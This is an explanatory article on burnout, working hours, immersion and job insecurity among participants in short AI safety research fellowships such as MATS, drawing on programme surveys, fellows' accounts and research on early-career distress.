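# Burnout and Wellbeing in Short, Intensive AI Safety Research Fellowships

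## How the fellowships work and what burnout means

A short AI safety research fellowship is a full-time, funded programme of roughly eight to twelve weeks in which a newcomer does a research project under a senior researcher, called a mentor. AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, through both technical work and policy. The best-documented fellowship is MATS, which runs in Berkeley and London. It started as SERI MATS and became the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program; the initials now stand for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security. MATS used to call its participants scholars and now calls them fellows. In January 2026, it reported that over 500 researchers had taken part since late 2021.

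Whether doing so much work in so little time burns fellows out depends partly on how the programmes run and partly on how one defines burnout.

### From application to extension

Getting in is hard, and the procedure keeps changing. For summer 2025, candidates filled in a general form and then applied to a particular mentor, who judged them independently (MATS, 2025). For summer 2026, the programme moved to central review. MATS counted about 2,200 applicants that summer, and a cohort holds about 120 fellows, so roughly one in eighteen got a place. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, applicants now choose broad research areas first, and those who advance choose "streams", each a research agenda with one or more mentors. Interviews, coding tests and work tests can follow. Applicants and streams then rank each other, and each successful candidate gets a single offer. MATS compares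 this to applying to PhD supervisors, which is apt because a fellow is attached to a mentor much more than to a course.

During the main programme, fellows commit to 40 hours of research a week, though some work far more, and MATS also expects them at most organised events. They meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and exchange messages in between. Most also have a weekly meeting with a research manager, a staff member who helps with planning and obstacles. Fellows spend the early weeks finding and narrowing a project. In the autumn 2026 stream run by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, for example, they have about a week to try out ideas before stating their preferences, and projects are assigned from the second week (MATS, *Autumn 2026*). Around the halfway point, fellows traditionally hand in a research plan. At the end, they present their work to people from the field at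 a symposium. All 87 fellows in the early-2026 cohort contributed to the poster session on 28 March (MATS, 2026).

Fellows can apply for an extension of six to twelve months of funded research with less supervision, which typically begins about two weeks after the main programme ends. In January 2026, MATS said that acceptance depended on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's written plan and poster. By September, MATS's job advertisement *Program Coordinator, Main Program* (2026) described a process of applications, mentor evaluations and committee input, with senior staff making the decisions. Most applicants are accepted, so by MATS's estimate about 60% of the time fellows spend in the programme now falls in the extension, rather than in the main programme that people usually mean by "doing MATS".

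The length of MATS's main programme has varied without a steady trend, which causes some confusion. It lasted eight weeks in summer 2023 (10 July to 1 September), after a month of remote training, and ten weeks in both winter 2023-24 (8 January to 15 March) and summer 2025. It grew to twelve weeks for early 2026, when an earlier edition of MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* gave the planned dates as 5 January to 27 March. The autumn 2026 schedule went back to ten weeks (28 September to 4 December), and the cohort that starts in January 2027 is due to have twelve. Claims about how ten weeks at MATS affects people therefore need a date, because only some cohorts lasted that long.

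Other fellowships follow much the same plan on a smaller scale. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative offered up to 15 places in its ten-week spring 2026 fellowship, scheduled for 2 February to 10 April in Harvard Square. Applicants had an interview with their prospective mentor. The fellowship offered one to two hours of mentoring a week, an $8,000 stipend, housing, weekday lunches and dinners, and 24-hour office access. Fellows could extend for up to four months, and about half of the first cohort had received funding to do so. At MATS, roughly three quarters of fellows carry on, so a Cambridge fellow who hoped to stay may have had more at stake during the ten weeks.

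### Where strain could come from

Some features of this design, including the fixed deadline, seem likely to cause strain whatever the people involved intend. The research is open-ended, but the symposium date is set. MATS says that fellows who thrive are willing to revise or abandon their first ideas, so its staff evidently expect false starts, yet these use up time that fellows need for the final project. In a ten-week cohort with a research plan due at the midpoint, fellows have about five weeks between committing to a project and presenting a poster on it. A fellow whose main experiment fails in week eight still has to present something at the symposium.

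Most fellows also have to move, and about half are international, by MATS's count in January 2026. MATS pays for travel and a private room, which removes most of the cost and much of the nuisance, but fellows may still be far from a partner, old friends or a familiar doctor. Immigration rules can also limit part-time work. MATS sometimes lets an exceptionally strong candidate with other serious commitments work 20 hours a week, but people on J-1 visas can do so only remotely or from the United Kingdom.

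Fellows share an office, meals and housing, and MATS adds parties, hikes and film nights every week. For someone who has been reading safety papers alone, in a country with hardly anyone to discuss them with, the company may well be the best thing about the programme. But living and working with the same people also makes it hard to get away from work. Fellows eat dinner with the people they measure their progress against, and two people who fall out over a project may still live in the same building.

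The mentor's double role probably matters most. The mentor teaches the fellow, often for little more than an hour a week, and later decides whether to give the endorsement that the extension depends on. A fellow who is stuck, sleeping badly, or privately convinced that the project is hopeless therefore has a reason to hide this from the one person who could make the project smaller. PhD students are in a similar position with their supervisors, but they usually have years to make up for a bad month, while a fellow has less than three months in all.

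### What counts as burnout

People use the word for anything from a bad Friday to a collapse. In *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019), the World Health Organization (WHO) defines burnout more narrowly, as a syndrome that results from chronic stress at work which has not been managed successfully. It has three dimensions:

- exhaustion, or a feeling that one's energy has run out;
- growing mental distance from the job, or negative and cynical feelings about it;
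- reduced professional efficacy.

The WHO includes burnout in the eleventh revision of its International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11) as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition. The definition applies only to work.

The January 2025 text, reproduced in Find-A-Code's *QD85 Burnout* (2025), changed the wording of the third dimension to "a sense of ineffectiveness and lack of accomplishment". This matters for newcomers to research, because someone three weeks into an unsolved problem may well feel ineffective, and may even be right, without being burnt out. The third dimension alone is therefore a poor sign of burnout in a fellow. Exhaustion together with growing indifference to a project the fellow used to care about would be much more worrying.

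Ordinary tiredness is easier to tell apart from burnout. A fellow who works late all week to finish an experiment, sleeps through Saturday and is curious about the results on Monday was only tired, because the stress was short and the fellow recovered with rest.

Chronic strain lies somewhere between the two. Here it means continuing trouble with rest, motivation and boundaries in people who still function at work. A survey that the psychology writer Spencer Greenberg discussed with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, illustrates this. His team got between 60 and 110 answers per question from people who work on AI, other existential risks, animal welfare and similar causes. Very few appeared to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder, yet 68% had difficulty switching off from work. Respondents were mostly aged 25 to 45 and had a range of jobs, so the figure is not an estimate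 for fellows. Greenberg also said that burnout can mean different things to different people, from a loss of motivation to feeling too stressed to function. That is much looser than the WHO's definition, so a survey percentage for "burnout" is hard to interpret without knowing which meaning the respondents were given.

Imposter syndrome is the private fear of not being good enough for one's position, or of having got it by mistake. Fellows can feel it on the first morning, whereas burnout develops over time.

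Burnout is harder to distinguish from depression or anxiety. The ICD-11 text excludes anxiety disorders, mood disorders, adjustment disorder and disorders specifically associated with stress, so a clinician who finds one of these should not label it burnout. In practice, the symptoms overlap. *Practical pathway for the management of depression in the workplace* reports mixed evidence on whether they are distinct. One systematic review concluded that burnout was related to depression and anxiety but appeared to be a different construct. However, a study that followed people over time found that burnout and depression developed together, and a meta-analysis of 14 studies found that exhaustion, the core symptom of burnout, largely overlaps with depression. *Examining the evidence base for burnout* finds no clear evidence that a distinct work-induced syndrome exists and proposes deleting burnout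 from the ICD-11.

The WHO's three dimensions are still a useful description of what to look for, whether or not that dispute is settled. But because burnout and depression overlap, exhaustion and hopelessness that a fellow puts down to burnout could be depression, which is treatable and won't necessarily lift when the programme ends.

### Why the last week is too early to tell

The WHO's definition requires chronic stress but doesn't specify how long it must last. Doctors in Sweden can diagnose exhaustion disorder, which researchers have proposed as the most valid clinical equivalent of burnout, according to *Symptoms that may be stress-related and lead to exhaustion disorder*. The diagnosis requires at least two weeks of symptoms in response to sources of stress that have been present for at least six months. *Exhaustion disorder*, a history of the diagnosis, notes that the Swedish experts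 who devised it expected those sources to be mainly work-related.

No MATS main programme has lasted close to six months. If the fellowship were the only source of stress, a fellow in a twelve-week cohort would reach the six-month Swedish threshold about fourteen weeks after the programme ended. For the eight-week cohort of summer 2023, it would have been about eighteen weeks. By then a fellow is well into the extension, in a new job, or looking for one. This is only a rough guide, because the six months are a rule for making a diagnosis, not a measurement of how quickly people wear out. Some fellows also arrive already stressed, for example after a miserable year in a PhD, and those months count towards the six.

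Research on other beginners also suggests a delay. *Longitudinal relationship between anxiety symptoms and occupational burnout dimensions* followed newly hired nurses through their first year. Early in that year, anxiety symptoms were linked mainly to later anxiety symptoms, with nervousness and restlessness associated with later worry. The study interprets this to mean that distress in new staff may first appear as persistent worry and tension, and only later as burnout. Hospital wards differ from research offices, so these findings can't establish when burnout would appear in a fellow. They do suggest that a burnout questionnaire given in week ten could miss people who are already distressed.

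Some evidence, however, suggests that burnout can begin early. *Examining the job burnout of Chinese hospitality management students in internships* argues that researchers have neglected early-career burnout because they assume it takes a long time to accumulate. It cites the view that burnout develops gradually but already starts during internships, when workplace demands exceed students' current abilities. *The Importance of Effective Organizational Socialization* (Frögéli, Annell and colleagues, 2022) notes that the original concept of burnout came from the experiences of new professionals. It names three resources that help people cope with entering a profession: knowing what the role requires, mastering its tasks, and feeling accepted by colleagues. Fellows in a residential program can feel accepted within days, but understanding the role and mastering its tasks may take much longer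 when their project is still undecided in week three.

These findings are compatible, because burnout could well begin in a ten-week programme and become visible only afterwards. In the edited interview that Rodriguez (2026) published, Greenberg describes a similar pattern in which people who work on catastrophic risks get frightened, push very hard, then burn out and have to rest.

This limits what end-of-programme satisfaction ratings can show. In January 2026 MATS reported an average rating of 9.4 out of 10 for its latest programme, with a median of 10, though it did not say how many fellows had answered. Scores like that are good evidence that fellows valued the experience, but weak evidence about how they were sleeping four months later or whether they still wanted to do research. Enthusiasm might even add to the risk if the fellows who enjoyed the main programme most are also the ones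 who keep up its pace in the extension after a two-week break. To find out, someone would have to survey the same fellows again, perhaps in the fourth and ninth months, including those who left after the symposium.

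## The case that intense weeks are sustainable

The strongest recent testimony for the format comes from a fellow who attended MATS from January to March 2026 and that May called the pace "surprisingly sustainable". The fellow thought that most of the cohort worked 10 to 12 hours a day from Monday to Friday, sometimes 14, plus 2 to 8 hours at the weekend, often with a party or an outing as well. The fellow's own day usually ran from about 9 am to 11 pm or midnight, with breaks.

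Five weekdays of 10 to 12 hours plus 2 to 8 hours over the weekend come to 52–68 hours, or 54–76 if the 2 to 8 hours apply to Saturday and Sunday separately. MATS asked for 40, as does Anthropic in its four-month fellowship. On this estimate, which leaves out any 14-hour days, most fellows worked 30% to 90% more than MATS asked.

But this was one fellow's impression of how long other people worked. After publishing the account, the fellow talked to more of the cohort, and most disagreed with the estimate and said the fellow had worked longer hours than average. Their response suggests that people can get through MATS on shorter weeks, which helps the case for the format. It also leaves less evidence that anyone can sustain 60 or 70 hours, since fewer fellows may have tried.

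### Trading chores for research

The fellow attributed this to MATS taking over most of what normally fills the rest of a week. Fellows don't have to find somewhere to live, shop for groceries, cook on weekdays or work out how to get to a gym, and friends are close by without any planning. In early 2026, they had $25 each for lunch and dinner from a delivery service. The fellow would have cooked to save money if MATS had offered the choice, and thought it helped that it didn't. For nearly everything else, such as a leak, an empty printer or a different monitor, fellows filled in a form and the operations staff dealt with it.

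MATS also pays for computing. In early 2026 the budget was $1,000 per fellow per week, and MATS planned to double it for the next cohort. One fellow at first started experiments at midnight so that the results would be ready in the morning. The fellow later realised that 32 graphics processors (the chips that train and run AI models) could do in half an hour what two could do in eight hours, for the same total processor time. A fellow with that budget has less reason to stay up to start an overnight run, though this one used the time saved to run more experiments.

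The table estimates how far fewer chores could make up for longer hours. It is based on someone who sleeps eight hours a night, which leaves 112 waking hours a week, and who normally spends two hours a day cooking, shopping, cleaning and commuting. The two-hour figure is only an assumption, and the table favors MATS by removing these chores at weekends too.

| Working week | Chores | Waking hours left |
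|---|---|---|
| 40 hours, ordinary job | 14 hours | 58 |
| 52 hours, fellowship | none | 60 |
| 68 hours, fellowship | none | 44 |
| 76 hours, fellowship | none | 36 |

At 52 hours, a fellow has about as much free time as someone with an ordinary job, so the explanation works well for the lower end of the estimate. At 68 hours, the fellow has 14 fewer free hours a week, or two a day, and that time must come out of rest, exercise, friends or sleep. Chores can also be restful. Half an hour of chopping onions gives a fellow a break from a failed experiment that a delivered meal with the same colleagues may not.

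A participant in MATS's second cohort attributed at least 15% of the programme's value to lunches and dinners at a shared office, because the conversation was so good. Yet the same person, who needs more than ten hours of sleep a night, was short of sleep almost every day for the first three weeks because social events ran late and the team met at 10 am. In *What I like about MATS and Research Management*, a MATS research manager names sleep as a common subject when fellows want help with life outside their research. So taking away chores gives fellows more time to rest, but they can spend that time on parties or more work.

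Enjoyment may matter as much as free time. A reader who commented on the 2026 account argued that people can happily give up a great deal for research, and that hard work leads to burnout only when they don't enjoy it and keep going because of guilt, social pressure or the salary. That seems too strong, because someone can love a project and still be exhausted by it. But it is plausible that long hours are easier to bear when people choose them and like the work. The fellow does seem to have enjoyed the program, calling it "a great time" and recommending that others apply, despite describing the hardest workers as being in "war mode".

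### Leaving the job search until later

The same fellow advised newcomers not to apply for jobs during the main programme. Technical hiring takes several weeks and requires preparation before each interview, so the fellow estimated that a serious search would take at least a day a week. Newcomers with no PhD, no major publications and no well-known collaborators benefit unusually much from a mentor's reference, and they earn a good one by doing good work on the project. Getting a job up to three months earlier is worth little by comparison. The extension then gives fellows an income and time to search, so they don't have to take the first well-paid job that comes up. The fellow made an exception for people who are already established, because a reference adds little for them.

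This is mainly an argument that long weeks are worth it, not that they are sustainable. But it is relevant to strain, because a fellow who puts off the job search has one less thing to do at night. Not everyone puts it off. According to *What I like about MATS and Research Management*, job applications are among the goals that fellows set and research managers help them keep to.

The argument about references is sound but incomplete. *What I like about MATS and Research Management* gives the default meeting between mentor and fellow as 30 minutes a week, half the minimum that MATS advertises. A mentor who sees so little of a fellow probably has to judge largely by results. But alumni think other things helped them too. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses, mostly from people who had stayed engaged with the programme. Of these, 32 credited better research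 or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference.

Hard work on a project should improve a fellow's skills, CV and reference, but making connections depends partly on time away from the desk. The 2026 fellow twice avoided a dead end because someone mentioned over dinner that another group was already working on the idea. Three more hours of experiments on either evening would have gone into duplicating that group's work.

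The advice also depends on getting into the extension. MATS says it recently accepted about 80% of applicants, so about one in five would finish the main programme with no extension and, if they had followed the advice, no job applications under way. Even those who get in may not find work afterwards. About five months after the extension that ended in July 2024, MATS heard from 18 of the 36 participants, and three of those 18 were unemployed. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to and succeeded. MATS attributed failed transitions partly to people having no backup plan, and proposed identifying people at risk early, such as those with visa problems.

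Three people are too few to show that postponing applications does harm, and nobody reported when those three had started looking. Still, postponing the applications but not the planning seems sensible. Finding out which employers can sponsor a visa might take an afternoon, and a fellow who does it in week four has nearly all of the main programme left for research.

### What fellows reported in winter 2023-24

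MATS ran its winter 2023-24 programme at Lighthaven, a renovated inn in Berkeley with six separate buildings, where fellows both lived and worked. Staff tried to keep living and work separate, but they worried that the thin boundary would be bad for fellows. When MATS asked the cohort about work-life balance in the first week, fewer fellows said they were concerned about it than in the previous cohort.

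When MATS asked again at the end of the ten weeks, 44 of the 56 fellows who answered (79%) said the balance felt appropriate, 8 (14%) reported too much work and 4 (7%) said they hadn't worked enough. MATS concluded that its worry had "proved to not be a significant problem".

Of the 63 fellows in the cohort, 56 answered, which is a higher response rate than many workplace surveys get. Even if all seven who didn't answer had felt overworked, the total would have been 15 out of 63, or 24%, and a clear majority would still have found the balance appropriate.

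Fellows also rated their likelihood of recommending MATS at 9.2 out of 10 on average. The net promoter score, which is the percentage of people answering 9 or 10 minus the percentage answering 6 or below, was +74, so at least 74% answered 9 or 10 and at most 13% answered 6 or below. Most of these fellows were probably not miserable, though people sometimes recommend experiences they found grueling.

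The main weakness of these results is that the fellows were a selected group. MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants that winter, and people who knew they would hate a ten-week sprint had little reason to apply. Those who did come were very keen. When MATS surveyed alumni after the summer 2023 programme, 35% said they would have taken part without a stipend. The results are therefore much better evidence that the people MATS admits can cope than that the format would suit newcomers to AI safety in general.

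What fellows call "appropriate" also depends on how keen they are. Someone who arrived expecting to work 65 hours a week and did so may well call the balance appropriate, as may someone who worked 45. The question also measured none of the three dimensions of burnout. A fellow could be exhausted and losing interest in the project, yet think ten weeks at MATS were worth it. A standard burnout questionnaire would have measured exhaustion directly.

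The timing probably made the answers more positive too. Fellows answered at the end, when the deadline had passed or nearly passed. Fifty of them applied for the extension, and MATS's executive team decided who got it. If these applicants thought staff could connect their answers with their names, they had a reason not to complain. The eight fellows who reported too much work may therefore be an undercount, though there is no way to tell by how much.

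The results are also two years older than the hours reported in 2026, and the work has changed since then because AI models now write much of the code. The 2026 fellow usually had Anthropic's coding assistant working on two experiments at once. When the fellow tried running four, the experiments had serious logical flaws, because the fellow couldn't keep track of them all well enough to check the assistant's work. The 2024 answers can't show whether ten hours of supervising several experiments is more or less tiring than ten hours of writing code for one.

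Newer surveys don't supply the missing data. MATS published its 9.4 average rating in January 2026 without any figures on work-life balance. The published results of the 2025 alumni survey cover jobs, funding and publications.

MATS reviewed the four-month extension for its winter 2023-24 cohort, using 16 responses to a survey at the end, 18 responses about five months later and discussions with staff. It reported that all 36 fellows who took part worked full-time and none dropped out. It also found that nobody had a major problem with the programme, although some had trouble with motivation and personal productivity, which could be a sign of chronic strain or simply of doing research with less supervision. On the whole this is encouraging, because people who had burnt out badly by March would have struggled to work full-time until July. But the review covered only those who continued, and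 if the main programme had worn some fellows out so much that they wanted to stop, they would most likely be among the 27 who didn't continue.

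## The case that the format is hard on newcomers

Most people who think these fellowships are hard on newcomers blame immersion or insecurity rather than long hours. Some say that fellows never quite stop working because they live, eat and socialise with people who believe that humanity's survival may be at stake. Others point out that a newcomer may go through several short posts, each with its own application, before finding a permanent job. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. A weekend with old friends might help a lot if the problem is immersion, but it would do little for someone whose funding is about to end.

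### Living inside the cause

The most detailed recent account of immersion comes from someone who spent the summer of 2026 in the Generator Residency at Constellation, a Berkeley office where people from many AI safety organisations work. Writing that August, they reported a fair amount of burnout and described one resident who arrived well connected in the field and fairly sure of making a major life change to work in it. That resident burned out quickly, moved back towards a more conventional career, and gave up some of the AI safety work they had been doing before the summer.

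Workload alone didn't seem to explain it. The resident already had trouble keeping work separate from the rest of life, and living in Berkeley made that harder. Colleagues talked about AI safety over lunch, housemates worked on AI, and people at evening events talked about AI safety too. A senior programme manager suggested that burnout can be common even among people who don't work the longest hours, because anyone who thinks their job reduces the risk of extinction always has a reason to do more. Many people also enter the field young, before they know what pace they can sustain or how much of their identity they want to base on a career.

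This is one second-hand account of someone who had the problem before arriving, and the writer wasn't confident that it was as widespread as it looked from Constellation. In the same account, several residents had basic problems with the senior people they worked with, who left expectations unclear and let tasks slip when nothing was urgent. These problems are a more ordinary possible cause. A fellow who spends one week of a ten-week project unsure what the mentor wants has lost a tenth of it, which could wear someone down whatever the project was about.

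Immersion can also be good for some people. The writer enjoyed much of it and thought that being around people who understood the work made an unusual career less lonely. Another person, who had recently gone back to an ordinary job on the East Coast, found AI safety "a bit crazymaking" to think about anywhere outside the Bay Area, because so few people nearby understood or sympathised. Someone like that might find the week after the fellowship harder than any week during it.

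The danger may be having only one circle of friends. *Personal, social and relational predictors of UK postgraduate researcher mental health problems* found more depression and anxiety among researchers who were lonelier or belonged to fewer social groups. Depressed people also drop out of groups, so the depression may have come first. Still, the finding suggests that a fellow who joins a local choir or climbing gym may be safer than one whose friends are all in the cohort.

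Immersion can also make people lose sleep. The participant in MATS's second cohort who lost sleep to late social events in the first three weeks thought tiredness had cut the value of the team's workshops by more than 20%. Sleeping too little became a habit even on nights with no events, and the participant also let exercise and healthy eating slip. They estimated that avoiding such mistakes would have made the programme 5–35% more valuable.

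But this participant needs between ten and a half and twelve hours of sleep a night. With an hour to get up and reach a 10 am meeting, they would have to be asleep by 10:30 pm at the latest, whereas someone who needs eight hours could stay out until nearly one. Most fellows at the same parties would have lost much less sleep. Other fellows seem more likely to share the experience of good habits lapsing easily in a new place.

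### War mode

Some people are glad to work this way. The fellow who called the early-2026 pace sustainable used the term "war mode" for a drive that many people at MATS seemed to have, especially the mentors from Anthropic. They worked extremely hard, apparently not for money, stock or promotion. The fellow described war mode as partly a drive to get more done and partly a loss of enthusiasm for everything else, such as wandering around a bookshop or seeing people one used to get along with. Fear about AI adds to the drive, and the fellow found it easy to work hard when things looked likely to go badly by default.

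A reader objected that this didn't sound sustainable for years, even if artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work) arrived between 2027 and 2030. The reader also worried that people in war mode would struggle to ask whether their work was worth doing, a question especially important for safety staff at a leading AI company. The fellow agreed that it couldn't last for years, and admitted having worked with such people only briefly and perhaps having misread them.

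The reader who argued that enjoyment protects people from burnout suggested that war mode may be how a strong preference for research looks to someone who doesn't share it, and that the sprint won't be very long if advanced AI is only a few years away. Another reader recognised the feeling but didn't make it sound enjoyable. Every day off or holiday with loved ones felt to them like a trade-off they might come to regret.

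Under the WHO's definition, people with burnout grow distant from their jobs, so war mode, which distances people from everything else, is nearly the opposite. The objection about years is also weak against a programme of ten or twelve weeks. The more immediate problem for a newcomer is that someone who has lost interest in everything except the research has very little to enjoy in the week when the main experiment fails.

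Newcomers may also conclude that they are expected to work in war mode, since they see it in the mentors whose endorsement they need. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that people in a community that admires hard work can end up competing over who pushes themselves hardest, even past the point where anyone admires it. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, said she wanted to work harder partly so that her manager would think well of her.

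### The survey of about 80 people

The only available numbers on this kind of strain come from Greenberg's survey, and people who quote them often overstate their relevance to fellowships. The sample is usually described as "approximately 80 people", a figure from Rodriguez's summary of the interview, which she recorded in June 2026. The number of respondents varied by question because some questions were optional and some people dropped out partway.

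Respondents picked the psychological challenges they faced from a list, and the median respondent picked six. The most common were difficulty switching off (68%), imposter syndrome (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). Of the respondents, 52% said these challenges did at least moderate harm to their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

The survey did not sample fellows, and its published results don't separate AI safety from other cause areas. Most respondents had worked in their field for less than ten years, a range that could include both first-time fellows and people running organisations. The 59% figure therefore can't be treated as the burnout rate among MATS fellows.

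The 59% figure is also less reliable than it looks. Greenberg described these people as having "some experience with burnout", which could include someone who had a bad few months three years ago and is now fine. Even a random sample of 80 people would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and this sample was far from random. People who are struggling have more reason to fill in a questionnaire about it, but anyone who had already burned out and left the field was unlikely to be asked.

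Research on academics suggests that the first of these biases is often the larger one. *Prevalence and Severity of Psychological Distress Among Early-Career Researchers*, which pooled 139 studies, found lower rates of distress in studies that sampled people at random or surveyed everyone. Surveying people in high-impact work in the same way might well bring the 59% down.

The interview is more useful on timing. Rodriguez spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. They described an early high in some clients, when the ideas are new and the work feels meaningful, followed by a low-grade sense of constant emergency. They said burnout, with cycles of sprinting and crashing, becomes more common as people stay longer. If newcomers follow this pattern, many would spend their ten weeks in the high and reach the harder stages afterwards. But some survey respondents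 said starting concrete work had reduced their anxiety, so a fellowship could be a relief to someone who had spent months reading about AI risk without acting on it.

### Is academia any different?

When an AI safety writer publicised these results in August 2026, a reader questioned whether the field is unusually harmful. The reader used an AI model to find comparisons and listed similar rates among PhD students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a PhD). The reader argued that people in AI safety have an incentive to blame their distress on the importance of their work, because that explanation is flattering, and that long hours, perfectionism, competition for status and uncertain careers might explain much of the distress.

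This is a good argument, but several of the comparisons don't match.

| Survey of high-impact causes, 2026 | Academic comparison | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 68% had difficulty switching off | 78% of PhD students put work-life balance among their top five concerns, 2019 | A ranking of worries, which everyone has |
| 54% reported anxiety or worry | 39% of Massachusetts postdocs had anxiety symptoms, 2022 | A score on a screening test |
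| 29% reported hopelessness or depression | 27% of the same postdocs had depressive symptoms | A score on a screening test |
| 32% reported loneliness or isolation | Almost 25% of Berlin doctoral researchers were severely lonely | Severe cases only, during a lockdown |
| 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of postdocs had considered leaving research, 2020 | Leaving only, during the pandemic |

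The 78% comes from a survey of PhD students that Inside Higher Ed reported. The loneliness figure is from *When crisis hits crisis*, which analysed answers from 222 doctoral researchers. The reader's source for burnout is *The Mental Health and Well-Being of Master’s and Doctoral Psychology Students*, a study of 62 students at a single Canadian university, a sample too small to represent academia.

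The reader also credited the anxiety and depression figures to a large international survey of postdocs by the journal Nature. They actually come from a smaller study. *Examining the associations between mental health, life balance, work-method autonomy* (Lo, Park and colleagues, 2024) studied 117 postdocs in Massachusetts, recruited through mailing lists and social media. The 51% does come from Nature, which surveyed more than 7,600 postdocs in June and July 2020. It is probably the closest match in the table, although Nature noted that its respondents were self-selected and that the pandemic was adding to their distress.

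Very few of Greenberg's respondents appeared to have a clinical disorder. *Prevalence and Severity of Psychological Distress* gives pooled estimates for early-career researchers of 29% for depression and 29% for generalised anxiety disorder. Taken at face value, these figures imply that clinical disorders are less common among people working on extinction risk and factory farming than among early-career researchers in general. The comparison is shaky because the two sources probably use different thresholds, but it counts against the idea that catastrophic risk makes this work uniquely damaging.

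Many biologists would recognise a fellow's trouble switching off from work, and it seems to do harm even when nobody thinks the world is at stake. In Lo and colleagues' sample, postdocs who felt more in control of the boundary between work and private life reported better life balance. Each extra point on a five-point scale of life balance went with 69% lower odds of depressive symptoms and 45% lower odds of anxiety symptoms. The study measured everything at one point in time, so low mood may instead have worsened people's sense of balance.

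### Short posts and repeated applications

Another reader drew the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. Early-career academics face low pay, no job security and too few jobs for the number of PhDs. AI safety is comparatively well funded and, this reader thought, lacks those pressures. If people in AI safety are just as distressed, something else must be causing it, and the obvious candidate is the burden of working on catastrophic risk.

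Another reply disputed the premise. The field may be well funded, but a newcomer often gets a post of three to five months, or less, and then has to apply for an extension, a grant, another fellowship or a job. Postdocs are insecure too, but their contracts usually run for years. AI safety may therefore have recreated academia's job insecurity with shorter contracts, in which case similar levels of distress in the two fields would not be evidence that working on catastrophic risk is especially distressing.

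The reply compared a 2025 estimate of about 1,100 full-time staff at AI safety organisations, which is probably too low, with a projection of 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026. It acknowledged that the first figure is the number of people in post at one time, while the second is a yearly total. If every place were full-time and lasted ten to twelve weeks, roughly 400 to 600 fellows would be at work at any one time, well below the number of staff. The bigger worry for newcomers is that the number of people finishing a fellowship each year could exceed the number of existing jobs, let alone vacancies. Some fellows are students who will return to their degrees, and some are counted twice because they do two fellowships, but many would still be looking for work.

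It is less clear how many people go from one fellowship to the next. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former participants in nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. It found that 21.5% had done another fellowship before or after, as the reply said, but only 11.1% had done one afterwards. That figure was 6.9% for MATS and 20.2% for ERA, another research fellowship. On these numbers, a minority of fellows do more than one fellowship, and it is fairly unusual to do another after MATS.

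The true share is probably somewhat higher, because current participants haven't had time to do another fellowship and people tend to leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles. By its own estimate, the study covers only a third to a half of all alumni. It also measured a narrow kind of insecurity, since a fellow who moves from the main programme to a MATS extension and then to a six-month grant has had three temporary posts without doing a second fellowship.

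A second fellowship isn't necessarily a bad sign either. One reader of the study pointed out that some people may need three months of funding and mentoring to change careers, while others may need six. The study didn't measure how participants felt about doing a second one.

It also could not include people who never got in. One newcomer in *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* describes six months of applying to "fellowship after fellowship without success". If insecurity is what wears people out, applicants whom no programme surveys may be under some of the worst strain.

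The evidence that insecurity causes distress comes mostly from academia. In the PhD survey that Inside Higher Ed reported, 79% of students ranked uncertainty about their career prospects among their top five concerns, just ahead of work-life balance. Nature linked postdocs' anxiety to years on successive short contracts. MATS fellows have similar reasons to worry, since even some who completed the extension were out of work five months later. But they also get help that many postdocs lack, such as free housing and the chance of a funded extension.

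### Who should suffer, and when

Suppose one fellow is on leave from a secure PhD position and shares a house in Berkeley with five other AI safety researchers. Another has quit a software job and spends the evenings in London with old friends who never mention AI. If immersion harms wellbeing, the PhD student should be worse off. If insecurity does, the former software engineer should be worse off, especially if a visa or a family depends on their next job.

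The timing should differ as well. Strain from immersion should build gradually, ease during time away from the field, and persist in those who get permanent jobs. It should also affect mentors. Strain from insecurity should rise before each decision, such as the one on extensions, fall soon after good news, return as the extension runs out, and largely disappear once someone signs a permanent contract.

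The existing data can't separate these patterns. Greenberg's published results don't distinguish people on short contracts from permanent staff. *Personal, social and relational predictors* found more depression and anxiety among UK researchers who were younger, worked longer hours or had spent longer on their PhDs. Someone in the fourth year of a PhD has had more time to become absorbed in the work, but is also closer to losing their income. The high rate of guilt in Greenberg's survey fits the moral-stakes explanation better, and one respondent wrote that "'I did enough today' almost never arrives". But many PhD students also feel guilty about taking a day off, and the academic comparison had no figure for guilt.

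In the main MATS programme, immersion seems a more likely source of strain than insecurity, because most fellows who apply for the extension get it and can put off the job search. Insecurity probably matters more towards the end of the extension, and earlier in programmes that fund fewer people to stay. MATS could test this with a short survey about sleep, worry and interest in work, given a week before the extension decisions and repeated a week after. A sharp improvement among fellows who got the extension would point to insecurity, while little change would suggest another cause.

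## Whether support staff and more time reduce the strain

A fellow who is sleeping badly or has stopped caring about the project needs to tell someone, but telling the mentor is risky while the extension is undecided. MATS therefore employs other staff for fellows to talk to. It also offers a longer extension than it used to, which gives fellows more time to recover from a bad first ten or twelve weeks. Fellows mostly like both, but it is much less clear that either prevents burnout.

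### Help from someone who isn't judging the research

Community managers' main job is to look after fellows. According to MATS's job advertisement *Community Manager (Berkeley)* (2026), they meet fellows one-on-one, give emotional support, talk through difficulties and help each person plan how to flourish. They also look out for unreported problems, put fellows in touch with other services, and run social events, some in the evening or at weekends. Candidates need two to five years' experience in some mix of community building, people management, counselling, coaching and mentoring. MATS doesn't ask for a clinical qualification, so the manager helps a fellow who may be depressed mainly by referring them to someone else.

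MATS's *Community Manager (London)* (April 2026) describes a similar job and calls it the first community hire in that city. The extension was the least supervised part of the programme, and in 2024 nearly half of its fellows worked from London, where MATS had research managers but no community team.

MATS keeps this support separate from evaluation, which it calls "air-gapping", so that a fellow can tell the community manager about a panic attack without putting their extension at risk. In its review of the winter 2023-24 programme, MATS acknowledged that fellows can be reluctant to tell their mentors about problems.

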